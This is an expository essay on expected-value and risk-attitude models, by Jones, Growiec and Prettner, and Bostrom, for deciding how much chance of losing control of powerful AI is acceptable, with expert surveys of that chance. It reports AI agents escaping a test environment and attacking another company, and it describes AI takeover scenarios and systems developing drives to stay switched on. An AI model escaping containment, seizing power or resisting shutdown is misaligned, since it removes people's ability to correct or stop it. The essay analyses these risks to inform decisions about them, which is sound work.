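# Risk attitudes and expected-value reasoning about small chances of losing control of powerful AI

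## The choice and the expected-value calculation

Expected-value reasoning is a way to decide whether to build a powerful AI system by weighing the possible gains against the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The possible gains include new medicines, great wealth and perhaps much longer lives, and the possible losses include people permanently losing control of the system. Philosophers, economists and decision theorists disagree widely about how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Some would accept only a chance far below one in a million, while some calculations favour going ahead at a chance above 90%. Most of that gap comes from a few assumptions, nearly all of which are inputs to one short calculation.

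### What there is to choose

A self-improving AI system helps make a better version of itself, which can then continue the work with little help from people. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, which could do the same. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Good attached the condition that the machine stay controllable enough.

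Early versions of self-improving AI already exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, proposes and tests changes to itself, and some of those changes make it better at making further changes. The same essay cautions that such results alone do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Researchers disagree about how near that is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026. About a quarter thought that AI could already improve itself recursively, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Because the poll was small and conducted online, it shows little more than the range of opinion.

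Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace a powerful AI system. Newspapers use the phrase more loosely. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. This was a serious failure of control, but it was not a loss of control in the stricter sense, because OpenAI could still contain the agents afterwards.

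In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe two ways humans could lose control to AI. Firms and governments might hand over one decision after another, because those that wait for slower human decisions lose out to those that don't. Or a system might take power because its goals conflict with human ones, for instance over energy and raw materials. Growiec and Prettner expect either kind of takeover to be irreversible, since machines' abilities would keep growing faster than people's.

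Losing control of powerful AI could lead to very different outcomes. In the best scenario considered, a benevolent system runs a fully automated economy for the good of human beings, who thrive despite having lost control. In others, people die out at once, die out much later, or survive in a drastically worse condition from which they can't recover. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become.

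A reader could accept a public warning about losing control of AI and reject one about human extinction without contradiction. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The same week, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

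### Probability, value and the baseline

No one can count how often civilisations have lost control of their machines, so a probability here has to be a degree of belief. If Anna's probability for some event is 10%, she is indifferent between a prize that she gets if the event happens and the same prize if she draws the one red ball from an urn of ten. (With extinction nobody would be around to collect. The bet only fixes what the number means.)

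Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes putting a number on the danger. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he told CNN a fixed percentage makes it sound like "a roll of the dice", when the outcome depends on what companies and governments do. He said the chance of disaster is "very low" on the right path and higher on the wrong one. This is a good reason to tie each probability to a plan, but a poor reason to do without probabilities, since anyone who calls one path safer than another is already comparing them. From here on, p is the chance of loss of control *if people go ahead* with a given system, at a given time, with given safeguards.

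The expected value of a plan is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000 and a 99% chance of nothing has an expected value of $10. Expected utility is calculated the same way from utilities, which measure how much an outcome matters and may grow more slowly than money, consumption or years of life. Suppose someone with $100,000 can toss a fair coin that will leave them with either $50,000 or $160,000. The expected value of the toss is $105,000, so by that measure they should accept. But if their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, the toss is worth the same to them as having about $89,000 for certain, so they should refuse.

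People who turn down a gamble like that are called "risk-averse", a term that covers three attitudes. They may value each further gain less than the one before, as in the coin toss. Expected utility can represent this. They may also give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them, even after the utilities account for diminishing gains. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to represent this attitude. Or they may dislike ambiguity, decision theorists' term for not knowing the odds, and prefer a known 10% chance of disaster to one that might lie anywhere between 0% and 20%. Each attitude requires a different calculation, and an argument against one does not refute the others.

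A plan also has to be compared with a baseline, which is what people should expect if they do not build or deploy the system, including any other dangers they would then face. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, for a world with slow AI progress, the median expert attributed only about 30% of the total risk to AI, and so most of it to other causes. It is therefore a mistake for a calculation to treat not building the system as perfectly safe.

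### The break-even probability

Let the baseline be worth 1, a future in which the system works and stays under control be worth B, and loss of control be worth L. B is more than 1 and L is less than 1. (An aligned system that took over and made everybody happy would count with the successes.) Going ahead then has the expected value

(1 − p) × B + p × L = B − p × (B − L).

This is larger than the baseline's 1 exactly when

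**p < (B − 1) / (B − L).**

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of loss of control at which going ahead and not going ahead are equally good. It equals what people gain from success, B − 1, divided by B − L, which is that gain plus what they lose in failure.

Suppose first that L = 0, meaning that everything of value stops. If success makes the future 10% better than the baseline (B = 1.1), the break-even probability is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. If success doubles the value of the future (B = 2), it is 50%. At B = 35, it is 34/35, or 97%. A multiple of 35 seems implausible if the benefit is wealth, because a fifty-fold rise in consumption need not make life fifty times better. Charles Jones's models of growth and extinction depend on this point. A multiple that large seems more plausible if the benefit is a life many times longer, as in Nick Bostrom's model of life expectancy.

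Many people will find it absurd to risk the survival of mankind on a coin toss in order to double the value of the future. They can object to the expected-value rule, or they can say that no real benefit would double that value. These objections lead to different theories.

L can vary. If people survive under an indifferent machine in a world half as good as the baseline, L is 0.5. If they survive in a condition worse than not existing, L is negative. An L of −1 means that their condition is as far below nonexistence in value as the baseline is above it.

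| Worth of loss of control (L) | Break-even at B = 1.1 | Break-even at B = 2 | Break-even at B = 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 50% | 97.1% |
| −1 | 4.8% | 33.3% | 94.4% |
| −10 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 75.6% |
| −100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 25.2% |

The break-even probability can be arbitrarily close to zero if loss of control is bad enough. With B = 2, anyone who thinks loss of control could be a million times as bad as the baseline is good gets a break-even probability just under one in a million. This is one way two people can use the same rule and agree about the benefits but end up at opposite ends of the range.

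L is itself an expected value, because losing control can end in several ways. Suppose it has a 50% chance of leading to extinction (worth 0), a 40% chance of leading to a diminished survival (worth 0.5) and a 10% chance of leading to something horrible (worth −10). Then L = 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and at B = 2 the break-even probability falls from 50% to about 36%. The least likely of the three outcomes has by far the largest effect on L.

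The baseline can change the answer just as much, and it depends on who is choosing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understand the stakes "but they are locked in a race to get there first", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Suppose a firm is certain that a rival will build the system anyway, with a 20% chance of losing control. If B = 1.1 and L = 0, the firm's baseline is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Getting there first with a 15% risk raises the expected value for the world to 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935, so the firm goes ahead. Yet a world in which neither firm builds the system is worth 1. The firm has calculated correctly, but its risk is well above the 9.1% that would be acceptable if everybody could stop.

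### What probabilities people give

Most of the numbers come from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people who had published at leading AI venues for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. With B = 1.1 and L = 0, the break-even probability falls between the two, so the calculation favours building only if one uses the median. How to combine the views of disagreeing experts is a separate problem. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) shows in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of responses ran from 0% to 70%.

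The question's wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. But that outcome is only part of the first one, so it cannot be more probable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

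A newer round, with answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024, came out in September 2026. The median answer to the same general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that, with three wordings pooled, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Even with a larger sample, these answers would still be informed guesses about an event without precedent.

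Other groups give different estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In an earlier tournament, the estimates of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, differed from those of specialists by a factor of about ten. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard had a median answer of around 50% before the event began. The audience chose to attend, so it was not a random sample, and the organisers had also changed the question slightly.

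Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median answer of 10%, with far less spread than among people. He thinks the models' answers probably reflect published surveys, so they add little independent evidence.

Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more. Sam Altman said in 2015, shortly before OpenAI became known, that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" (quoted in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*), but he gave no figure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers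 absurdly high. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, believes the probability is effectively zero.

Some of these people mean extinction while others include disempowerment, and they may set the deadline at ten years or 2100, or set none. These differences can't fully explain why estimates range from zero to 99%. People therefore disagree about whether the chance of losing control is "small", and it would be a mistake to assume that it is. In the table above, with B = 1.1, a 5% risk is acceptable if L = 0 but slightly too high if L = −1.

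### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with a list of technical concepts.

The answers fell into two clusters. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they behave badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, people see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers on average rated the claim that we can always turn AIs off at 1.3, while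 academics rated it at 2.9.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. He concludes that explaining the concepts better would help. That may be true, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, many of them from a single fellowship programme. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that concern comes from not understanding the technology.

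The sceptics have reasons besides unfamiliarity. According to the Los Angeles Times, optimists point out that people, firms and governments have usually fixed dangerous technologies as problems emerged, and that even a very capable AI would need human beings to build and operate things in the physical world. And 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who doubt the worst predictions still take the subject seriously. Field did not ask for probabilities, so his data cannot show how much of the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy the two clusters explain. But the data suggest that part of the gap may come from disagreement over whether advanced systems will have goals of their own, and whether people could still switch them off if they did.

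## How much extra wealth is worth a risk of extinction

Two people who agree on the chance of losing control can still disagree about B, the value of success relative to the baseline. If success mostly means wealth, B depends on how much a large rise in wealth improves a life. Economists have a standard method for calculating this, and in one of the models below, changing a single number in that method lowers the break-even probability from 35% to under 2%.

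### The falling value of extra consumption

An extra $1,000 a year matters a great deal to someone who lives on $2,000 and hardly at all to someone who lives on $2 million. Economists call the value of a little more consumption marginal utility, and the curvature γ measures how fast it falls as consumption grows. *Why wait?* (2026) defines relative risk aversion as the percentage by which marginal utility falls when a person's resources grow by 1%. Under "constant relative risk aversion", this percentage is the same for rich and poor, and it equals γ. Doubling someone's consumption then cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half at γ = 1, a quarter at γ = 2 and an eighth at γ = 3.

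The utility function that behaves this way is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1,

where c is consumption and the constant ū fixes how good life is compared with death. The earlier coin toss between $50,000 and $160,000, worth about $89,000 with logarithmic utility, is worth only $76,000 at γ = 2 and $67,000 at γ = 3.

More importantly, utility has an upper limit when γ is greater than 1. The term with c in it is then negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it, and even infinite wealth has a finite value. At γ = 1 there is no such limit, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

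### Running a dangerous machine year by year

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this utility function to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In his simpler model, people choose how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that any survivors then consume the same amount forever.

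The model also requires a price for a year of life, which economists derive from the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for a safety measure that lowers everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average the measure prevents one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is the rate at which people trade money against small risks, and it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

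Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility of consumption c and u′(c) is marginal utility.

One more year of AI raises consumption by g in every later year. It also brings a chance δ of losing all those later years, each worth v(c) years of consumption. People should therefore continue as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

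**v(c) = g/δ.**

Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. There is a stopping point because v(c) rises with consumption. Richer people have better lives to lose, and if γ is above 1, they also gain less utility from a further 10% increase in consumption.

Let g be 10% and δ be 1%. Then g/δ = 10, so people should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. (Jones says he made up the values of δ to show how the model behaves.)

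With logarithmic utility, and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c. This reaches 10 when log c = 4, meaning consumption has risen 55-fold. At 10% annual growth, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

With γ = 2 the formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7. People then run the AI for four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a total extinction risk of 4%. With γ = 3 they stop after less than two and a half years, with 27% more consumption and a risk of 2%.

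If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below v's starting value of 6. A year of AI then brings an expected loss of 2% of 6, or 0.12, and a gain of only 0.10, so people should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. With logarithmic utility, raising δ from 1% to 2% therefore lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to zero, and both values of δ lie well within the range of expert disagreement.

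The "not at all" result is just as sensitive to the inputs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would make v about 4.5. With that value of v and δ = 2%, people with logarithmic utility would run the AI for about five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%.

Making the AI safer can also raise the total risk that people accept. If the annual risk δ falls from 1% to 0.5%, people following the logarithmic rule run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. At γ = 2 the effect is small, since the total risk stays below 5.5% whatever δ is.

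### A single gamble for faster growth

Jones's richer model is closer to the calculation in the previous section. In it, people decide once whether to adopt AI. Adoption carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone, and if they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The cut-offs Jones reports are break-even probabilities with L = 0.

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it approaches 7 as consumption grows. Jones discounts future utility at 1% a year after allowing for births, and a death rate of 1% a year raises the effective rate to 2%. Utility of 7 for ever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350, which no amount of wealth can exceed. The 1/c term reduces this by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with ordinary 2% growth, so the baseline is worth 325. With 10% growth the reduction is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so success is worth 341.7. B is therefore only 341.7/325 = 1.05, and the break-even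 probability of extinction is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Infinite consumption from the first day would remove the shortfall altogether. Success would be worth 350, and the break-even probability would be 7.1%.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
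| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The ceiling on utility explains the drop from the top row to the rows below. At γ = 2, an average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so more wealth can improve life by at most a sixth. At γ = 3, the maximum is 6.5, so more wealth can improve life by at most a twelfth. Ordinary growth would provide some of that gain anyway.

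Raising γ lowers the value of extra wealth. It doesn't make extinction any worse or make people more afraid of it, because today's life is worth 6 and death is worth 0 in all three rows. The model doesn't include an attitude that gives extra weight to catastrophe.

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and any gamble short of certain annihilation is worth taking in the model. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1. Most readers will also dislike this conclusion, but we can't measure γ by whether we like what it implies.

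### Cutting the death rate

The two right-hand columns of the table assume that AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This matters far more than the growth rate. At γ = 2, the effective discount rate falls to 1.5%, the ceiling is worth 7/0.015 = 466.7, and the break-even probability rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones says this is because deaths avoided are "in the same units" as extinction. In this model, extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting.

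If AI brings only wealth, people who discount the future less should accept less risk of extinction, since they have more to lose. When Jones lowers his discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the break-even probability of extinction for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the break-even probability to 91% at both values of γ.

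The 91% comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Adding the death rate to −0.45% gives an effective discount rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant stream of utility is then worth 182 times its yearly value at the first rate and 2,000 times at the second, so B is about 11. Jones picks −0.45% to keep these values finite, since at −0.5% the effective rate with AI would be zero and success would have infinite value. A somewhat higher rate would have given a figure well below 91%.

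A large part of the gain in the model goes to extra people, because births stay constant and fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Jones responds with a simpler case, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of their lives doubles total welfare and justifies a risk of up to 50%. The population no longer grows endlessly, but it still ends up twice as large, and most of those who benefit have yet to be born. Nick Bostrom's models avoid this complication by starting from the life expectancy of people now alive.

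*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a pseudonymous forum post, tried several ways of valuing a larger population. Jones's original version gave an acceptable risk of 30%. Letting AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year increased that to 52%. Assuming that extra people add less and less value, as extra dollars do, lowered it to 36% with a logarithmic curve and 8% with a steeper one. These are one person's rough calculations, and the curves are not based on any data. Still, they suggest that if AI affects population size, how quickly the value of extra people declines can matter as much as how quickly the value of extra money does.

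### Growiec and Prettner's more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner, an imaginary person who decides for everyone, would take in return for faster growth. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner then accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (One passage has 0.0028%, but the results table and the discussion have 0.28%.) The highest acceptable chance is 45% at γ = 1 and about 1 in 87,000 at γ = 2.

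In another scenario, extinction is certain but comes later. The same planner would go ahead if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. This bizarre-sounding result follows from discounting the future at 3% a year. Everything after the first 196 years then makes up about 0.28% of the total discounted value, so losing it is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything.

The 0.28% is far below Jones's figures, even though the planner's γ is lower than 2 and the promised growth is three times as fast. The gap comes from the value each model places on life, not from curvature. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner assign zero utility to life at bare subsistence, and their results require people today to consume about 47,000 times that amount. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth some 430 years of consumption,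 so people have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. For an American, it would put the value of a statistical life near $700 million, about seventy times the usual figure.

If we keep the paper's growth rates, discount rate and γ, but value a year of life at six years of consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The paper presents its conclusions as robust, and its tables vary curvature, discounting and growth. But they hold the starting level of consumption fixed, and the result depends on that level more than on most of the parameters they vary. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary attitudes to wealth and safety rule out nearly all risk.

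### Paying to reduce the risk

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make the system safe if someone is going to build it in any case. At γ = 1, with the same growth and discount rates, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption, every year for ever. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because with growth at 30% a year, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up about a quarter of consumption.

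Both figures assume that the money buys complete safety. Jones asks in his 2025 paper what to spend when it buys only some. By the usual value of a statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than the average American's share of a whole year's GDP, which is about $85,000. If s is the share of GDP that goes on reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

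s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million at $56,000 a year is about 180 years. Jones guesses that effectiveness is at least 0.01 and takes the risk to be 1%. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the United States should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

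His full model gives a far larger answer. He assumes that the risk over the coming decade is 1%, that half of it cannot be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from effectiveness, which is 0.01 in the quick sum and about 0.28 in the full model. Nobody has measured it. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts two question marks over the 0.01. (His slides carry the year 2023, although the papers they discuss are from 2024 and 2025.)

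Jones deals with the uncertainty by running the model ten million times with different inputs. The extinction risk varies between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that people can remove varies between none and all. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, and zero in a third of them, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. The inputs are still Jones's guesses, so the 65% is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is best.

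Jones supports the result by comparing it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a death rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that this may not have been the right amount. Lashkari adds that the virus killed identifiable people and the costs of slowing it were fairly clear, while both the danger from AI and the remedy are more speculative. He also notes that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how fast companies develop it, so a government could not choose its safety spending separately from its use of AI. Jones's two papers treat these as separate choices.

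These are fair criticisms of the 15.8%. But the case for spending something, unlike the break-even calculations, doesn't depend on how good success would be. The $10 million leaves out any benefit from AI, and the baseline counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Someone who rejects all of Jones's cut-offs can still accept that it is worth paying to reduce a 1% risk of death, provided the spending does reduce it.

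### What the evidence says about γ

Jones's one-off model gives low cut-offs for wealth only if γ is well above 1, so the source of the estimate of γ matters. Growiec and Prettner say that reasonable estimates lie between 0.7 and 2, mostly above 1.

Lashkari gets a lower range for γ from more directly relevant evidence on how spending on safety rises with income. In the studies he cites, the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income. Under Jones's utility function, this elasticity should equal γ + 1/v, so if v is 6, γ lies between about 0.3 and 0.8. If γ were 2, doubling a person's income would more than quadruple what they would pay for a year of life, whereas the studies suggest that this amount would at most double.

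This is a serious problem for the low cut-offs. Jones uses the value of a statistical life to set how good life is today, but the way that value changes with income suggests a γ at which utility has no upper limit. If Lashkari's range held at every level of wealth, the prospect of infinite consumption would justify almost any gamble.

There is no good reason to think γ stays the same at every level of consumption. The studies compare people with ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed someone choose between 50 and 500 times today's average consumption in a world where everyone else is equally rich. Utility could follow γ = 0.8 up to the income of a millionaire and flatten out afterwards. Whether utility has a ceiling depends on what money could still buy for people who already have everything now on sale, which estimates of γ from today's incomes don't measure.

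Estimating γ from choices between small gambles raises a different difficulty, because those choices may partly reflect attitudes that have nothing to do with the value of wealth. Someone with $100,000 may well refuse a fair coin toss that wins them $110 or loses them $100. If curvature alone explained the refusal, γ would have to be about 90, which would limit the acceptable risk in Jones's one-off model to about 1 in 48,000, even for infinite consumption. That γ is implausibly high. People who refuse such a bet probably dislike losing as such, or don't think about their total wealth. Applying a γ estimated this way to extinction could therefore make the limit on acceptable risk much too strict.

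### One number for several attitudes

*Why wait?* notes that γ in these models describes both aversion to risk and how marginal utility falls over time as consumption grows. A high γ therefore means that people dislike gambles and also see little point in making a richer future even richer.

Both effects contribute to Jones's 7.1%. At γ = 2, people are still a seventh short of the greatest possible utility. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, infinite wealth would be worth a one-in-seven risk, or 14.3%. But with the future discounted, ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. At γ = 3, the ceiling on utility alone gives 7.7%, and ordinary growth reduces that figure by two thirds.

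Someone might reasonably hate gambling with their own savings and still be happy to make sacrifices for much richer descendants. A single γ cannot describe both attitudes. Growiec and Prettner admit this and mention Epstein-Zin-Weil utility functions, which separate the two, but leave the calculation to future work. They also warn that it is unclear how someone's wish to smooth consumption over time relates to their caution about extinction, and ask readers to treat the results with care.

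### Giving death a value of zero

The model sets the utility of death to zero, but any other number would do, because the value of a statistical life fixes the difference in utility between being alive and being dead. The more important assumptions are that extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths of all the people in the model, and that nothing worse can happen. The model therefore treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, which many people would reject.

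Loss of control need not end in extinction either, and the break-even probability depends on how good or bad the outcome is. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, B is about 1.05, and the formula from the previous section gives a break-even probability of 4.9% if the outcome is extinction (L = 0). This rises to 9.3% if people survive in a world half as good as the baseline (L = 0.5). For outcomes worse than extinction, it falls to 2.5% if L is −1 and about 0.5% if L is −10. Even with near-logarithmic utility, the break-even probability falls from 35% at L = 0 to less than 5% at L = −10.

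### One American for everybody

Finally, the models describe one representative person, an average American. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and someone who consumes twice as much values it at 13. In the year-by-year model with δ = 1%, the poorer person would want to run the AI until the total risk reached 11%, the average person would stop at 4%, and the richer person would not run it at all. In a 2024 Stanford GSB Insights article, republished by SIEPR, Jones likewise suggests that poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk. He adds that his results are not meant as prescriptions.

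The formula fails for people who are much poorer. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means such a life is worse than death. Yet billions of people live on less than that, and they go to great lengths to stay alive. Jones recognizes part of the problem, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life can't be worth less than a year's consumption, since someone who loses the year loses that consumption too. At γ = 2, the formula violates this rule when consumption is below about $11,400 a year.

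With logarithmic utility the zero point is about $100 a year, so this problem almost disappears. But logarithmic utility also produces the 35%. The curvature that lowers the break-even probability of extinction also leads to absurd conclusions about the lives of the poor, at least when everyone has the same ū. One could give different people different values of ū or γ, but then there would be no single break-even probability for humanity.

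Growiec and Prettner think that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who make the decisions may be unusually willing to take risks, and Jones makes a similar remark about entrepreneurs. In Jones's one-off model, a company head with nearly logarithmic utility would accept, on the public's behalf, a 30% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. If the public's γ is 2, its own break-even probability is 4.9%.

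## Longer lives as the benefit, and when to take the risk

In Jones's model, longer lives justified far more risk than greater wealth did. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his whole analysis on this kind of benefit, asking how a very powerful AI system would change how long people now alive can expect to live, and how good those years would be.

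### Risky surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gets many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly this position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which opponents of building superintelligence sometimes use, because someone who plays Russian roulette starts out healthy and gains nothing by surviving.

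The comparison relies on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the fact that later generations would never exist doesn't make it worse. Bostrom adopts this view for the paper and leaves to later work an analysis that includes future generations.

His first calculation uses only two numbers, the years people have left now and the years they would have if medicine kept their risk of death low. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live another 1/0.0007, or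 about 1,400, years on average.

Suppose that launching the system kills everyone at once with probability p and otherwise gives everyone those 1,400 years. Life expectancy is then (1 − p) × 1,400, which is more than 40 whenever

**p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.**

This is the break-even formula with B = 35 and L = 0.

Bostrom claims that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, given these assumptions. He does not claim that people should accept a 97% risk. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting, and it treats the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one. He adds that even his more elaborate models don't by themselves support any particular policy. But he concludes in his abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and he summarizes the practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to the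 capability quickly and then being ready to slow down before using it at full scale.

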